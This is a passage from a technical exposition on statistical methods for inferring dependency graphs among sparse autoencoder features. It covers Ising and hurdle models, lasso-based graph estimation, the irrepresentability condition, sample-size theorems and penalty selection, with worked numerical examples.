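where the superscript marks the −1 and 1 version. The graph and the signs of the couplings are the same in both, but a coupling of 0.5 in one paper can be as strong as a coupling of 2 in another. A field can even change sign. The two versions fit any dataset equally well, so the choice between them is a matter of interpretation. Haslbeck and colleagues suggest 0 and 1 where the states are the presence and absence of something, which is how most people think of a feature firing.

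An Ising model with finite fields and couplings gives every firing pattern a nonzero probability, so it always satisfies positivity. It can therefore only approximate a strict rule. For example, if a poodle feature never fires without a dog feature, the best-fitting coupling between them is infinite. The model also has no terms for interactions among three or more features.

### Covariances of on/off variables

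Inverting a covariance matrix is much simpler than fitting an Ising model, and the zeros of the inverse sometimes give the right graph for on/off variables too. In *Structure estimation for discrete graphical models*, Loh and Wainwright (2013) worked out when this happens.

The first example has four features in a chain, 1–2–3–4, each with a field of 0.1, and a coupling of 2 along each edge. The inverse covariance matrix has zeros exactly where the chain has no edge. But if a fourth coupling joins feature 4 back to feature 1, making a ring, the inverse has no zeros, even though the ring has no edge between 1 and 3 or between 2 and 4.

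This again happens because the inverse covariance captures only straight-line effects. In a chain or any other tree, one feature is enough to separate two features that are not neighbours. That feature is either on or off, so a straight line captures its effect exactly. Loh and Wainwright prove that the inverse covariance matches the graph for all trees, and also for graphs made of fully connected groups that overlap in at most one feature. In the ring, it takes two features to separate 1 from 3, and a straight line can't capture their combined effect. In the example with a field of −4.1, the first neighbour to fire raised a feature's chance of firing by 9 percentage points, and the second raised it by another 37.

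A product term can account for the difference. Loh and Wainwright added a fifth variable to the ring, $x_1 x_3$, which is 1 when features 1 and 3 both fire. The inverse of the larger covariance matrix then has a zero for features 2 and 4, as it should, although the entry for 1 and 3 is still not zero. In general, the products to add depend on the graph, which the researcher is trying to find. Loh and Wainwright also give a version that works without knowing the graph, by regressing each feature on products of the others, but a large dictionary has too many products for this to be practical.

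The size of the mismatch depends on the fields and couplings. The first row of this table is Loh and Wainwright's ring, and the other rows are the same ring with different parameters.

| Field | Coupling | Share of tokens where each feature fires | Partial correlation, neighbours | Partial correlation, non-neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 98% | 0.10 | 0.003 |
| −2 | 2 | 50% | 0.38 | 0 |
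| −4.1 | 2 | 2% | 0.10 | 0.003 |
| −6 | 4 | 0.4% | 0.18 | 0.04 |

In the second row, symmetry removes the mismatch. The chance of firing is 12 percent with no neighbours firing, 50 percent with one and 88 percent with two, so the steps are equal and a straight line fits perfectly. With states of −1 and 1, this symmetry occurs when the field is zero. With states of 0 and 1, as here, the balanced field is −2, and a field of zero would leave a mismatch. Even with balanced fields, a mismatch can return in graphs with cycles where features have three or more neighbours.

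SAE features are far from balanced. The third row is the first row with firing and not firing swapped, which makes the features rare without changing any of the partial correlations. The mismatch of 0.003 is small next to 0.10, but a few million tokens are enough to make it statistically significant, so a researcher who keeps every significant edge would include the ring's two diagonals, which are false edges. In the fourth row, where the features are rarer and more strongly coupled, the false edges are almost a quarter as strong as the true ones. Logistic regression is safer because it works directly with the log odds and so allows for the uneven steps.

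### Hurdle models

A hurdle model describes both whether a variable is zero and how large it is when it isn't. McDavid, Gottardo and colleagues (2016), in *Graphical Models for Zero-Inflated Single Cell Gene Expression*, built one for measurements of gene activity in individual cells, where many genes register zero in any given cell. Write $y$ for the list of activations and $v$ for the matching list of zeros and ones that records which features fire. The logarithm of the density is

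$$\log f(y) = v^{\top} G\, v + v^{\top} H\, y - \tfrac{1}{2}\, y^{\top} K\, y - \text{constant}.$$

The matrix $G$ links the firing of one feature to the firing of another, as in an Ising model. $K$ links their strengths, like a precision matrix for the features that fire. $H$ links the firing of one feature to the strength of another, so it has two entries per pair, one for each direction. An edge joins two features unless all four of their entries are zero. Strengths are Gaussian given the firing pattern, but SAE activations are never negative, so it makes sense to take logarithms of the nonzero values first.

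McDavid and colleagues support this model over a truncated one partly by arguing that most zeros in their data are not small values that the instrument missed. One piece of evidence is that the logarithms of the nonzero values form a roughly symmetric hump, which they would not expect from a distribution with its lower part cut off. An SAE's encoder does cut off low scores, but a feature's strength and its firing may still relate to other features in different ways, which a hurdle model can represent.

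McDavid and colleagues also tested whether the choice of model matters. In simulations with links of all four kinds, the hurdle model found more of the true edges than the alternatives at the same rate of false ones. When the only links were between whether one gene fired and whether another did, logistic regression did better, because the hurdle model estimated three unnecessary parameters per pair. They then fitted several models to 65 genes in 465 human immune cells, keeping about 24 edges from each. The Gaussian and logistic graphs had no edges in common. The logistic graph included a strong negative link, absent from the Gaussian and hurdle graphs, between two genes that biologists already knew to oppose each other.

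Some of this disagreement may be noise, as 465 cells is a small sample. But preparing the same data differently had a similar effect. The Gaussian graph above used centered data. Without centering, most of its edges changed and it came to resemble the logistic graph. The nonzero values all varied little compared with their distance from zero, so the uncentered Gaussian model mostly captured whether genes were active. The same could easily happen with SAE features whose strengths vary little when active.

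*Directed Graphical Models and Causal Discovery for Zero-Inflated Data* (Yu, Drton and Shojaie, 2020) extends the undirected model to estimate the direction of edges. Under a weak assumption, zero-inflated data determine the direction of every edge, which Gaussian data generally cannot do. But even the undirected model would need over 500 million pairwise parameters for a dictionary of 16,384 features.

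### What binarizing discards

An Ising model requires binarized activations, which record only whether each feature fires. An activation barely above zero then counts the same as the strongest in the corpus. If two features fire independently but their strengths rise and fall together when both are active, the edge between them disappears. A feature that fires on every token drops out of the graph, however much its strength varies.

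Binarizing can also add edges. Suppose C is the same feature as at the start of this section, but A's chance of firing now depends on C's strength. It is 10 percent when C is 0, 26 percent when C is 1 and 90 percent when C is 5. B depends on C in the same way, and A and B fire independently given C's value. These chances are linear in C, so the partial correlation of A and B given C is correctly zero. If we record only whether C fires, A and B each fire on 58 percent of the tokens where it does. If they were independent on those tokens, they would fire together on 34 percent of them, but they do so on 44 percent. The excess comes from C's strength, which affects both features but is missing from the binarized data.

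*A Conditional Independence Test in the Presence of Discretization* (Sun, Yao and colleagues, 2024) proves that, for Gaussian variables, if two dependent variables are independent given a third, they are no longer independent given a binned version of the third. In the earlier chain of features for judges, legal text and contracts, splitting all three at their midpoints gives judges and contracts a partial correlation of 0.14 instead of zero. The paper's test corrects for this by estimating the correlations of the original variables from the binned ones, much as the truncated copula does. However, it reduces every variable to two bins, and the lost information makes real dependence harder to detect. The group's later paper, *A Sample-Efficient Conditional Independence Test in the Presence of Discretization* (2025), replaces it with a test that avoids this reduction.

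When binarizing adds an edge between A and B, the edge correctly describes firing, because A does help predict B if one knows only which features fire. The edge is wrong only as a description of the full activations, so the right model depends on which of the two the graph is meant to describe.

| Question | Model | Meaning of an edge | What the model leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does one activation improve a linear prediction of another? | Gaussian | A nonzero partial correlation | Nonlinear dependence, which can hide edges or add false ones |
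| Are two continuous variables, such as raw scores, dependent given the rest of a small set? | Gaussian copula | Conditional dependence | Large numbers of exact zeros |
| Are the values behind the activations dependent, including those too low to register? | Truncated copula | Conditional dependence between hidden variables | Differences between how firing and strength behave |
| Does the firing of one feature help predict the firing of another? | Ising | A nonzero coupling | All information about strength, and links among three or more features |
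| Does the firing or strength of one feature help predict the firing or strength of another? | Hurdle | At least one of four nonzero parameters | Links among three or more features |

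## Estimating the graph and the conditions for recovery

Getting a graph from any of these models requires fitting the model to a sample of tokens. The usual methods are the nodewise lasso and the graphical lasso for the Gaussian model, and logistic regression with a lasso penalty for the Ising model. Statisticians have proved that all three methods recover the true graph from enough data, under certain conditions. The least obvious condition, irrepresentability, can fail with only four features. When it does, the estimate can contain a false edge no matter how much data there is.

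### Nodewise lasso

In a regression of one feature on all the others, the nonzero coefficients mark its neighbours. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2006), in *High-dimensional graphs and variable selection with the Lasso*, estimate these regressions one feature at a time. For feature $a$, the lasso chooses the coefficients $\beta_b$ that minimize

$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\Big(x_{ta}-\sum_{b\neq a}\beta_b\,x_{tb}\Big)^2+\lambda\sum_{b\neq a}|\beta_b|.$$

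Here $n$ is the number of tokens and $x_{ta}$ is the activation of feature $a$ on token $t$, measured from its mean. The first term is half the average squared error, and the second is the penalty. (Meinshausen and Bühlmann leave out the half, so a penalty of 0.1 here is 0.2 in their paper.)

The residual is the part of feature $a$ that the coefficients fail to predict. At the solution, its covariance with every included feature has absolute value exactly $\lambda$. The penalty excludes a feature, setting its coefficient to exactly zero, when the other features leave a residual whose covariance with it is at most $\lambda$ in absolute value.

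The full procedure has four steps:

1. Rescale all features to the same variance. Otherwise the penalty would treat them differently depending on their units.
2. Run one lasso per feature, with all the other features as predictors.
3. Take the features with nonzero coefficients as the estimated neighbours.
4. Combine the neighbourhoods into one graph.

The last step is necessary because the lasso for $a$ may select $b$ when the lasso for $b$ does not select $a$. The AND rule draws an edge only if each variable's lasso selects the other variable, and the OR rule draws one if either does. Meinshausen and Bühlmann found little difference between the two rules in practice, and none in the limit of infinite data when their conditions hold. Ambroise, Chiquet and Matias (2008) object in *Inferring sparse Gaussian graphical models with latent structure* that the rules can still give different graphs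 on a real sample, with no principled way to choose between them.

The method can work with fewer samples than variables. Meinshausen and Bühlmann simulated a Gaussian graph with 1,000 nodes, at most four neighbours per node and 1,747 edges. From 600 observations, each rule recovered 1,109 of the true edges and added two false ones.

### Graphical lasso

The graphical lasso estimates the whole precision matrix at once, so it needs no rule for combining neighbourhoods. Ravikumar, Wainwright and colleagues (2008), in *High-dimensional covariance estimation by minimizing ℓ1-penalized log-determinant divergence*, write it as

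$$\hat K=\arg\min_{K}\Big\{\mathrm{tr}(SK)-\log\det K+\lambda\sum_{i\neq j}|K_{ij}|\Big\},$$

where $S$ is the sample covariance matrix and $K$ must be positive definite. For Gaussian data, the first two terms measure how badly $K$ fits, and the penalty applies to every entry off the diagonal. A widely used algorithm updates one row at a time, and each update is itself a lasso problem.

The solution satisfies a condition similar to the one for the nodewise lasso. The inverse of $\hat K$ is a fitted covariance matrix, and its entry for each pair of features differs from the sample covariance by exactly $\lambda$ if the pair has an edge and by at most $\lambda$ if it doesn't.

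The size of the covariance matrix is a practical obstacle. For 131,072 features, it has about 17 billion entries and takes up 69 gigabytes at four bytes each. Nodewise regressions can run separately on different machines.

### Penalized logistic regression

For an Ising model, the joint likelihood contains the constant $Z$, which has too many terms to compute for a large dictionary. Ravikumar, Wainwright and Lafferty (2010), in *High-dimensional Ising model selection using ℓ1-regularized logistic regression*, avoid it by working with one feature at a time, since the chance that a feature fires given all the others doesn't involve $Z$. For each feature $a$ they minimize

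$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log P_\theta\big(x_{ta}\mid x_{t,rest}\big)+\lambda\sum_{b\neq a}|\theta_{ab}|,$$

where $\theta_{ab}$ is the coupling between $a$ and $b$. The nonzero couplings are the estimated neighbours. The remaining steps are the same as for the nodewise lasso, with logistic regression in place of linear regression.

Their version codes the states as −1 and 1 and leaves out the fields. By symmetry, every feature in such a model fires on exactly half of all tokens. SAE features fire far less often, which greatly affects how many tokens are needed.

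### Irrepresentability

A penalty that removes weak coefficients also shrinks the strong ones. Suppose the lasso has included exactly the true neighbours of a feature, a set we can call $N$. Because it shrank their coefficients, the residual still has a covariance of $\lambda$ with each of them. A non-neighbour that correlates with the neighbours will then correlate with the residual too. Its covariance with the residual works out to $\lambda$ times

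$$\Sigma_{jN}\,\Sigma_{NN}^{-1}\,\mathrm{sign}(\beta_N),$$

where $j$ is the non-neighbour, $\Sigma_{jN}$ holds its covariances with the neighbours, $\Sigma_{NN}$ is the covariance matrix of the neighbours, and $\beta_N$ holds their true coefficients. In words, predict the non-neighbour from the true neighbours by ordinary regression, flip the sign of each coefficient whose neighbour has a negative effect on the target, and add them up.

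The non-neighbour is excluded only if its covariance with the residual is at most $\lambda$, so this sum must be at most 1 in absolute value, which is the irrepresentability condition. Because $\lambda$ cancels, a smaller penalty can't fix a violation.

Meinshausen and Bühlmann call the condition neighbourhood stability. They prove that if the value is above 1 for any non-neighbour, the probability that the lasso avoids false neighbours goes to zero as data accumulate, for penalties that shrink at the rate their theorem uses. They also state that the condition always holds for Gaussian variables if the graph has no cycles, or if the precision matrix is diagonally dominant, meaning that each diagonal entry is larger than the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row.

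Many weak correlations can together violate the condition. If a feature has ten mutually independent neighbours, all with positive coefficients, then a non-neighbour with a correlation of 0.11 to each of them has a value of 1.1, even though the ten neighbours explain only 12 percent of the non-neighbour's variance.

### A false edge that more data cannot remove

The following example has only four features. $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent with variance 1, and

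$$Y = X_1 + X_2 + \text{noise}, \qquad X_3 = 0.6\,X_1 + 0.6\,X_2 + \text{noise}.$$

The noise in $X_3$ has variance 0.28, which gives $X_3$ a variance of 1. The two noise terms are independent of each other and of $X_1$ and $X_2$. For example, $X_1$ might be a feature for legal text, $X_2$ for numbers, $Y$ for case citations and $X_3$ for section numbers in statutes.

Given $X_1$ and $X_2$, only noise remains in $Y$ and $X_3$, so $Y$ and $X_3$ are conditionally independent and the dependency graph has no edge between them. With infinite data, ordinary regression of $Y$ on the other three features gives coefficients of exactly 1, 1 and 0. But the irrepresentability value for $X_3$ is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, which is above the limit.

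With a penalty of 0.1 and infinite data, a lasso that used only $X_1$ and $X_2$ to predict $Y$ would shrink each coefficient from 1 to 0.9. The residual would be $0.1X_1 + 0.1X_2$ plus noise, and its covariance with $X_3$ would be 0.06 + 0.06 = 0.12. That is more than the penalty, so the lasso also selects $X_3$.

Its coefficient follows from a trade. Raising the coefficient on $X_3$ by $c$ allows the lasso to lower those on $X_1$ and $X_2$ by $0.6c$ each with almost the same predictions. The total size of the coefficients falls by $1.2c - c = 0.2c$, which saves $0.02c$ in penalty. The cost is that $c$ times the noise in $X_3$ enters the prediction, which adds $\tfrac{1}{2}\times 0.28\,c^2$ to the error term. The best trade is

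$$c=\frac{0.02}{0.28}\approx 0.071.$$

The coefficients on the true neighbours become $0.9 - 0.6 \times 0.071 \approx 0.857$. The lasso returns 0.857, 0.857 and 0.071, so the graph gains a false edge.

Other penalties don't help, as the solutions with infinite data show.

| Penalty | Coefficients on $X_1$ and $X_2$ | Coefficient on $X_3$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.986 | 0.007 |
| 0.1 | 0.857 | 0.071 |
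| 0.4 | 0.429 | 0.286 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 1.2 | 0 | 0 |

The false neighbour has a nonzero coefficient at every penalty between 0 and 1.2. From 0.7 upward, its coefficient is the only nonzero one, because a single coefficient on $X_3$ can stand in for two coefficients on the real neighbours while adding less to the penalty term. A researcher who raised the penalty to keep only the most robust edges would lose both true edges and keep the false one.

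The AND rule doesn't necessarily help either. If the noise in $Y$ has variance 1 and we rescale $Y$ to unit variance, $Y$'s irrepresentability value in the regression for $X_3$ is 1.15, and $Y$ and $X_3$ then select each other.

Thresholding removes the false edge. At a penalty of 0.1, any cut-off between 0.071 and 0.857 leaves only $X_1$ and $X_2$. As the penalty falls toward zero, the false coefficient falls with it and the true ones approach 1, so the gap widens.

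The signs of the coefficients also matter. Suppose $Y = X_1 - X_2 + \text{noise}$ and everything else is the same. The irrepresentability value is then 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. After shrinkage the residual is $0.1X_1 - 0.1X_2$ plus noise, which has zero covariance with $X_3$, so the lasso correctly returns 0.9, −0.9 and 0. But features on the same topic tend to fire together, so the coefficients of a feature's neighbours will often have the same sign.

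Whether real SAE features violate the condition in a feature graph is an empirical question, because it depends on how their activations correlate across tokens. Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026) write in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* that the large dictionaries trained on language models necessarily violate it, but they mean a regression that predicts an activation vector from the dictionary's directions. Checking the condition directly requires knowing the true neighbours, but one can drop the small coefficients and compute the value for the neighbours that remain. Here that value would be 1.2, a clear warning that the condition may not hold.

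### The graphical lasso's stricter condition

The graphical lasso has its own version of irrepresentability, which applies to pairs of features. Ravikumar and colleagues define a matrix $\Gamma = \Sigma \otimes \Sigma$ with a row and a column for every pair. For Gaussian data, its entries amount to covariances between products of features, such as $X_1X_2$ and $X_1X_3$. Writing $E$ for the pairs with an edge (together with each feature paired with itself) and $E^c$ for the rest, the condition is

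$$\big\lVert \Gamma_{E^cE}\,(\Gamma_{EE})^{-1}\big\rVert_\infty \le 1-\alpha$$

for some $\alpha$ above zero. The norm adds up the sizes of the entries in each row and takes the largest total. In words, the products for missing edges must not be too predictable from the products for true edges.

The graphical lasso condition can fail where the nodewise condition holds. The four features above form a diamond, with every possible edge except the one between $Y$ and $X_3$. $X_1$ and $X_2$ have an edge because conditioning on their common effects makes them dependent. Ravikumar and colleagues analyze a diamond in which every feature has variance 1, the two middle features are uncorrelated, and the features joined by each of the other four edges have correlation $\rho$. The nodewise condition is $2|\rho| < 1$, which holds for $|\rho|$ below 0.5. The graphical lasso condition is $4|\rho|(|\rho|+1)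 < 1$, which holds only for $|\rho|$ below about 0.21. Meinshausen had already shown that the graphical lasso fails on this graph at any sample size once $\rho$ exceeds $\sqrt{1.5}-1$, or about 0.22.

The graphical lasso can estimate the wrong graph even for the chain of judges, legal text and contracts. With infinite data and a penalty of 0.1, it lowers the fitted covariance of each true edge from 0.8 to 0.7. Without an edge between judges and contracts, their fitted covariance would be 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, which is 0.15 below the observed 0.64. The rule allows a difference of at most 0.1, so the graphical lasso adds a false edge with a partial correlation of about 0.10.

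The nodewise lasso recovers this chain correctly at the same penalty. When it predicts judges from legal text with a coefficient of 0.7, the residual's covariance with contracts is 0.64 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.08, which is below the penalty of 0.1. The graphical lasso also recovers the correct chain at a much larger penalty, anywhere between 0.6 and 0.8.

Hubs cause the same difficulty. When one feature is connected to three others that are not connected to each other, Ravikumar and colleagues find that their graphical lasso condition holds only for correlations below 0.414, while the nodewise condition holds for any correlation below 1. They don't know whether the graphical lasso condition is stricter for every graph. For SAE features, where one general feature may link many specific ones, these examples favour the nodewise lasso.

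### The recovery theorems

When irrepresentability holds with some margin, the number of tokens required grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. The most exact result is for a single lasso regression. Wainwright (2006), in *Sharp thresholds for high-dimensional and noisy recovery of sparsity*, considers a target with $s$ true neighbours among $p$ Gaussian predictors. If the predictors are independent, the lasso recovers the neighbours and their signs with a probability approaching 1 when

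$$n > 2s\log(p-s)+s+1$$

by some fixed proportion, and with a probability approaching zero when $n$ is below that number by some fixed proportion, whatever the penalty. For ten neighbours among 131,072 features, this is about 247 samples.

The guarantee for correlated predictors requires more. Wainwright uses a form of irrepresentability that ignores signs, in which the sizes of the coefficients for predicting any non-neighbour from the neighbours must add up to at most $1-\epsilon$. (By this measure the example with opposite signs still fails, although the lasso succeeds on it.) The sufficient number of samples then grows by a factor of

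$$\frac{C_{max}}{\epsilon^2\,C_{min}},$$

where $C_{max}$ is an upper limit on the largest eigenvalue of the predictors' covariance matrix and $C_{min}$ is a lower limit on the smallest eigenvalue for the neighbours alone. A small $C_{min}$ means that the neighbours nearly duplicate one another. If the sum is 0.9, $\epsilon$ is 0.1, and that alone multiplies the requirement by 100.

The theorem also requires the penalty to be large compared with $\sqrt{\log(p-s)/n}$, so that chance correlations with thousands of non-neighbours stay below it. The penalty must still be small compared with the smallest true coefficient, or the lasso would remove real neighbours too.

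The theorem for the graphical lasso has the same ingredients. Let $d$ be the largest number of neighbours of any feature and $\theta_{min}$ the size of the weakest true edge, measured as an entry of the precision matrix. If the other quantities stay fixed, Ravikumar and colleagues prove that the graphical lasso recovers every edge and its sign with high probability when $n$ is at least of order

$$(d^2+\theta_{min}^{-2})\log p$$

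and the penalty is of order $\sqrt{\log p/n}$. The data need not be Gaussian for the precision matrix to be right, but the logarithm depends on light tails. If only some of the variables' moments are bounded, a power of $p$ replaces $\log p$.

For logistic regression, Ravikumar and colleagues impose the conditions on a covariance matrix that gives each token a weight of $4q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the feature's chance of firing given all the others. Tokens on which the other features leave the outcome uncertain therefore count most. The neighbours' part of this matrix must have a smallest eigenvalue of at least $C_{min}$, and irrepresentability must hold with a margin of $\alpha$. The penalty must satisfy

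$$\lambda \ge \frac{16(2-\alpha)}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{\log p}{n}},$$

and $n$ must exceed a constant times $d^3\log p$. With high probability, the method then excludes every false edge and finds every true coupling of at least $10\sqrt{d}\,\lambda/C_{min}$. If the conditions hold in the sample itself, and not only in the distribution it came from, $d^2\log p$ tokens are enough.

| | Nodewise lasso | Graphical lasso | Penalized logistic regression |
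|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Gaussian | Light-tailed | On/off, Ising model without fields |
| Irrepresentability applies to | Features | Products of two features | Features, on weighted tokens |
| Tokens needed, up to a constant | $(d+\theta_{min}^{-2})\log p$ | $(d^2+\theta_{min}^{-2})\log p$ | $d^3\log p$ |
| Weakest edge found, up to a constant | $\sqrt{\log p/n}$ | $\sqrt{\log p/n}$ | $\sqrt{d\log p/n}$ |

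All three theorems assume that the samples are independent and that no feature is nearly determined by the others, which rules out near-duplicate features. The penalty they require also depends on quantities that are unknown in practice, so the penalty for real data has to be chosen another way.

### Methods that avoid irrepresentability

The lasso can get coefficients approximately right even when it selects the wrong set, so thresholding runs the lasso and then deletes every coefficient below a cut-off. Instead of irrepresentability, it requires the largest estimation error to be smaller than half the weakest true edge, and someone has to choose the cut-off. In the worked example at a penalty of 0.1, the cut-off has to be above 0.071 to remove $X_3$, which would also remove a real neighbour whose coefficient had shrunk to 0.05.

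The adaptive lasso gives each feature its own penalty. It divides $\lambda$ by the size of the feature's initial coefficient estimate (or a power of that size), so features with small initial coefficients are penalized heavily. With initial estimates of 0.857, 0.857 and 0.071 and $\lambda$ at 0.1, the penalties are about 0.117 for each true neighbour and 1.4 for $X_3$. After the second round of shrinkage, the residual's covariance with $X_3$ is 0.14, a tenth of the penalty it would have to exceed for $X_3$ to enter the model.

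The adaptive lasso instead needs a good initial estimate. If the initial estimate had used a penalty of 0.8, it would have contained only $X_3$. The penalties on $X_1$ and $X_2$ would then be infinite, so the second round could never recover them. In a related setting, Chaudhry and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial data whose true directions were highly correlated, and found that the adaptive lasso often collapsed to degenerate solutions.

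Some proofs of recovery for Ising models don't require irrepresentability. In *Sparse Logistic Regression Learns All Discrete Pairwise Graphical Models*, Wu, Sanghavi and Dimakis (2018) run a logistic regression for each feature with a cap on the total size of the coefficients, then keep the edges whose estimated coupling is at least half of $\eta$, a lower limit on the true couplings. They also construct graphs that violate irrepresentability and confirm that the method recovers them from enough samples.

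The price is in the number of samples. Define the width $w$ of the model as the largest total, over all features, of the size of a feature's field plus the sizes of its couplings, with states of −1 and 1. For $p$ features and a failure probability of $\delta$, a sufficient number of samples is of order

$$\frac{w^2\,e^{12w}}{\eta^4}\,\log\frac{p}{\delta}.$$

The width $w$ includes the field, so rare firing alone makes it large. If a feature fires on one in 1,000 of the tokens where no other feature fires, its log odds there are −6.9, so $w$ is at least 3.45. The exponential factor is then about $10^{18}$, a million times the number of tokens in a trillion-token corpus.

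Interaction screening, a method from Vuffray, Misra and colleagues (2016), in *Interaction Screening*, replaces the logistic loss with

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\exp\Big(-\sum_{b\neq a}\theta_{ab}\,x_{ta}\,x_{tb}\Big),$$

again with states of −1 and 1. At the true couplings, the exponential exactly cancels the part of the distribution that links feature $a$ to the others. In the reweighted data, $a$ then looks unrelated to every other feature, and on average the loss is at its minimum. Vuffray and colleagues add a lasso penalty and set small estimated couplings to zero. No prior knowledge of the graph is necessary for the first step, but the cut-off depends on the weakest true coupling.

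Here the number of samples sufficient for recovery grows as $e^{6\beta d}$, where $\beta$ is the strongest coupling and $d$ the largest number of neighbours. An earlier result cited by Vuffray and colleagues shows that any method that works on every Ising model needs a number of samples that grows at least roughly as $e^{\beta d}$. Strong couplings make groups of features switch on and off together, so the rare tokens on which only some of them are active carry most of the information about which edges exist.

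For 131,072 features, each with ten neighbours and all couplings at 0.5, the lower limit is about 57 samples, while the guarantee at a 5 percent risk of failure requires about $5 \times 10^{23}$. A given graph could need almost any number in between. The follow-up paper *Optimal structure and parameter learning of Ising models* (2016) reports that interaction screening performed well in extensive simulations and on data from a D-Wave quantum computer.

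### Rare firing at dictionary scale

These formulas may not apply directly to an SAE. For 131,072 features with at most ten neighbours each, $d^2\log p$ is 100 × 11.8, or about 1,180. A researcher could collect that many tokens from a few web pages.

But the formula leaves out constants. The explicit constants in the graphical lasso theorem raise the requirement to more than 20 billion tokens, even with every other quantity at its most favourable. The theorem for logistic regression requires a penalty of at least 1.6 with 1,180 tokens, but any penalty of 1 or more gives an empty graph, because the average product of two variables that are −1 or 1 can't exceed 1. To guarantee finding a coupling of 0.5 between features with ten neighbours, this theorem requires at least 12 million tokens.

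Constants like these usually overstate how much data is needed. In simulations of grids and stars with up to 225 variables, Ravikumar and colleagues varied the sample size from about $d\log p$ to a little over $20\,d\log p$. Within that range, the method went from failing to recover the whole graph to recovering it reliably. The same range for the SAE would be about 120 to 2,400 tokens. However, every variable in those simulations was on half the time, so even a small sample contained many examples of each combination of two variables.

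Suppose instead that every feature fires on one token in 1,000, close to the average for the Gemma 2 layer mentioned earlier. Two independent features then fire together only once per million tokens. In a sample of 1,180 tokens, a typical feature fires about once, and 31 percent of features never fire.

The dictionary has 8.6 billion pairs of features, and with ten neighbours per feature, 655,360 of them are true edges. In those same 1,180 tokens, about 10 million unlinked pairs would fire together at least once by chance. Many of those pairs would be highly correlated in the sample, since a single shared token can account for most of either feature's activity there.

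A million tokens are still too few. Suppose each true edge has a coupling of 2, with states of 0 and 1. This multiplies the odds of firing by 7.4, so a linked pair fires together about seven times in a million tokens, compared with once for an unlinked pair. That difference would be convincing for a single pair chosen in advance, but across the whole dictionary about 715,000 unlinked pairs would reach seven by chance, more than the number of true edges. With ten million tokens, the expected counts are about 73 and 10, and almost no pairs would be misclassified.

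Negative edges take more data to find. If one feature completely prevents another from firing, the only evidence is that they never fire together. In ten million tokens, about 390,000 unlinked pairs would also never fire together, just by chance. With closer to 30 million tokens, there would probably be no such unlinked pairs.

These are best cases because they treat tokens as independent, count pairs without adjusting for other features, and give every feature the same firing rate. Real rates vary widely around the average, and two independent features that each fire on one token in 100,000 would fire together only once in ten billion tokens. For pairs like that, a missing edge usually means only that the sample held no information about them. If the product of two features' firing rates and the number of tokens is well below 10, the data can reveal only a very strong positive link between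 them.

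## Setting the penalty and separating edges from noise

The recovery theorems require a penalty that depends on unknown quantities, so researchers have to choose one from the data. The penalty they choose largely determines how many edges the graph has, but it does not show which of those edges are real.

### How the penalty sets the number of edges

If all features have variance 1, any penalty above the largest correlation in the sample gives an empty graph. As the penalty falls, edges appear, and the same data can yield a graph of almost any density, so a sparse graph does not show that the features have few dependencies.

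Separate clusters in a graph aren't evidence that its edges are real, because random edges form them too. Placing 10,000 edges at random among 131,072 features would connect about 18,500 of them into roughly 8,500 separate groups.

The graphical lasso's clusters are exactly the ones a researcher would get, without any conditional analysis, by joining every pair of features whose sample correlation exceeds the penalty. Suppose no feature in one group has a sample correlation above the penalty with any feature in another group. A graph with no edges between the groups gives those pairs a fitted covariance of zero, which is within the allowed distance of the sample value, so the graphical lasso leaves the groups unconnected.

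### Cross-validation

Cross-validation splits the sample into parts, often ten. For each candidate penalty, the researcher fits the model to nine parts, measures how well it predicts the tenth, and repeats this until each part has been held out once. The researcher then chooses the penalty with the lowest average error. *Enhancing comorbidity network inference with risk-enriched health trajectories embedding* (2026), which maps relations between diseases, suggests this method for the nodewise lasso.

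Cross-validation selects for low prediction error, and the penalty that predicts best is usually too small to recover the graph. A larger penalty keeps out false neighbours, but it also shrinks the coefficients of true ones, which makes predictions worse. Suppose a feature has ten strong neighbours among 131,072 features that are uncorrelated in the sample. The penalty that predicts best lets in about 130 false neighbours, because each adds very little prediction error. A penalty that let in only one false neighbour would increase the error due to misestimated coefficients by more than half.

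Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, saw the same problem in data on vitamin production by bacteria, which covered 4,088 genes in 115 samples. They shuffled all but six of the genes across samples so that the shuffled genes could have no real link to vitamin production. The model chosen by cross-validation still included 14 of them. Liu, Roeder and Wasserman (2010), in *Stability Approach to Regularization Selection (StARS) for High Dimensional Graphical Models*, ran simulations with 400 samples from a graph with 100 variables. Cross-validation found every true edge, but only 14 percent of the edges it drew were true.

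### Extended BIC

The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) charges a graph for each edge, so an edge has to improve the fit by enough to pay for itself. Foygel and Drton (2010), in *Extended Bayesian Information Criteria for Gaussian Graphical Models*, add a charge that grows with the number of features:

$$\mathrm{BIC}_\gamma(E) = -2\,\ell(E) + |E|\log n + 4\gamma\,|E|\log p.$$

Here $|E|$ is the number of edges and $\ell(E)$ is the log-likelihood of the best Gaussian model with those edges. The researcher sets $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 and picks the graph with the lowest score. Setting $\gamma$ to 0 gives the ordinary BIC.

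The extra penalty matters a great deal for a large dictionary. The table covers adding one edge at a time to an empty graph, given 131,072 independent Gaussian features and 200 samples.

| $\gamma$ | Charge per edge | Smallest correlation that pays for an edge | False edges expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.3 | 0.16 | 180 million |
| 0.5 | 28.9 | 0.37 | 670 |
| 1 | 52.4 | 0.48 | 0.004 |

Foygel and Drton use the graphical lasso to produce up to 100 candidate graphs, then refit each one without a penalty before scoring it, so that shrinkage doesn't count against the sparser graphs. In their simulations, a $\gamma$ of 0.5 was a good compromise. The ordinary BIC selected more false edges, while higher values of $\gamma$ missed more of the weak true edges.

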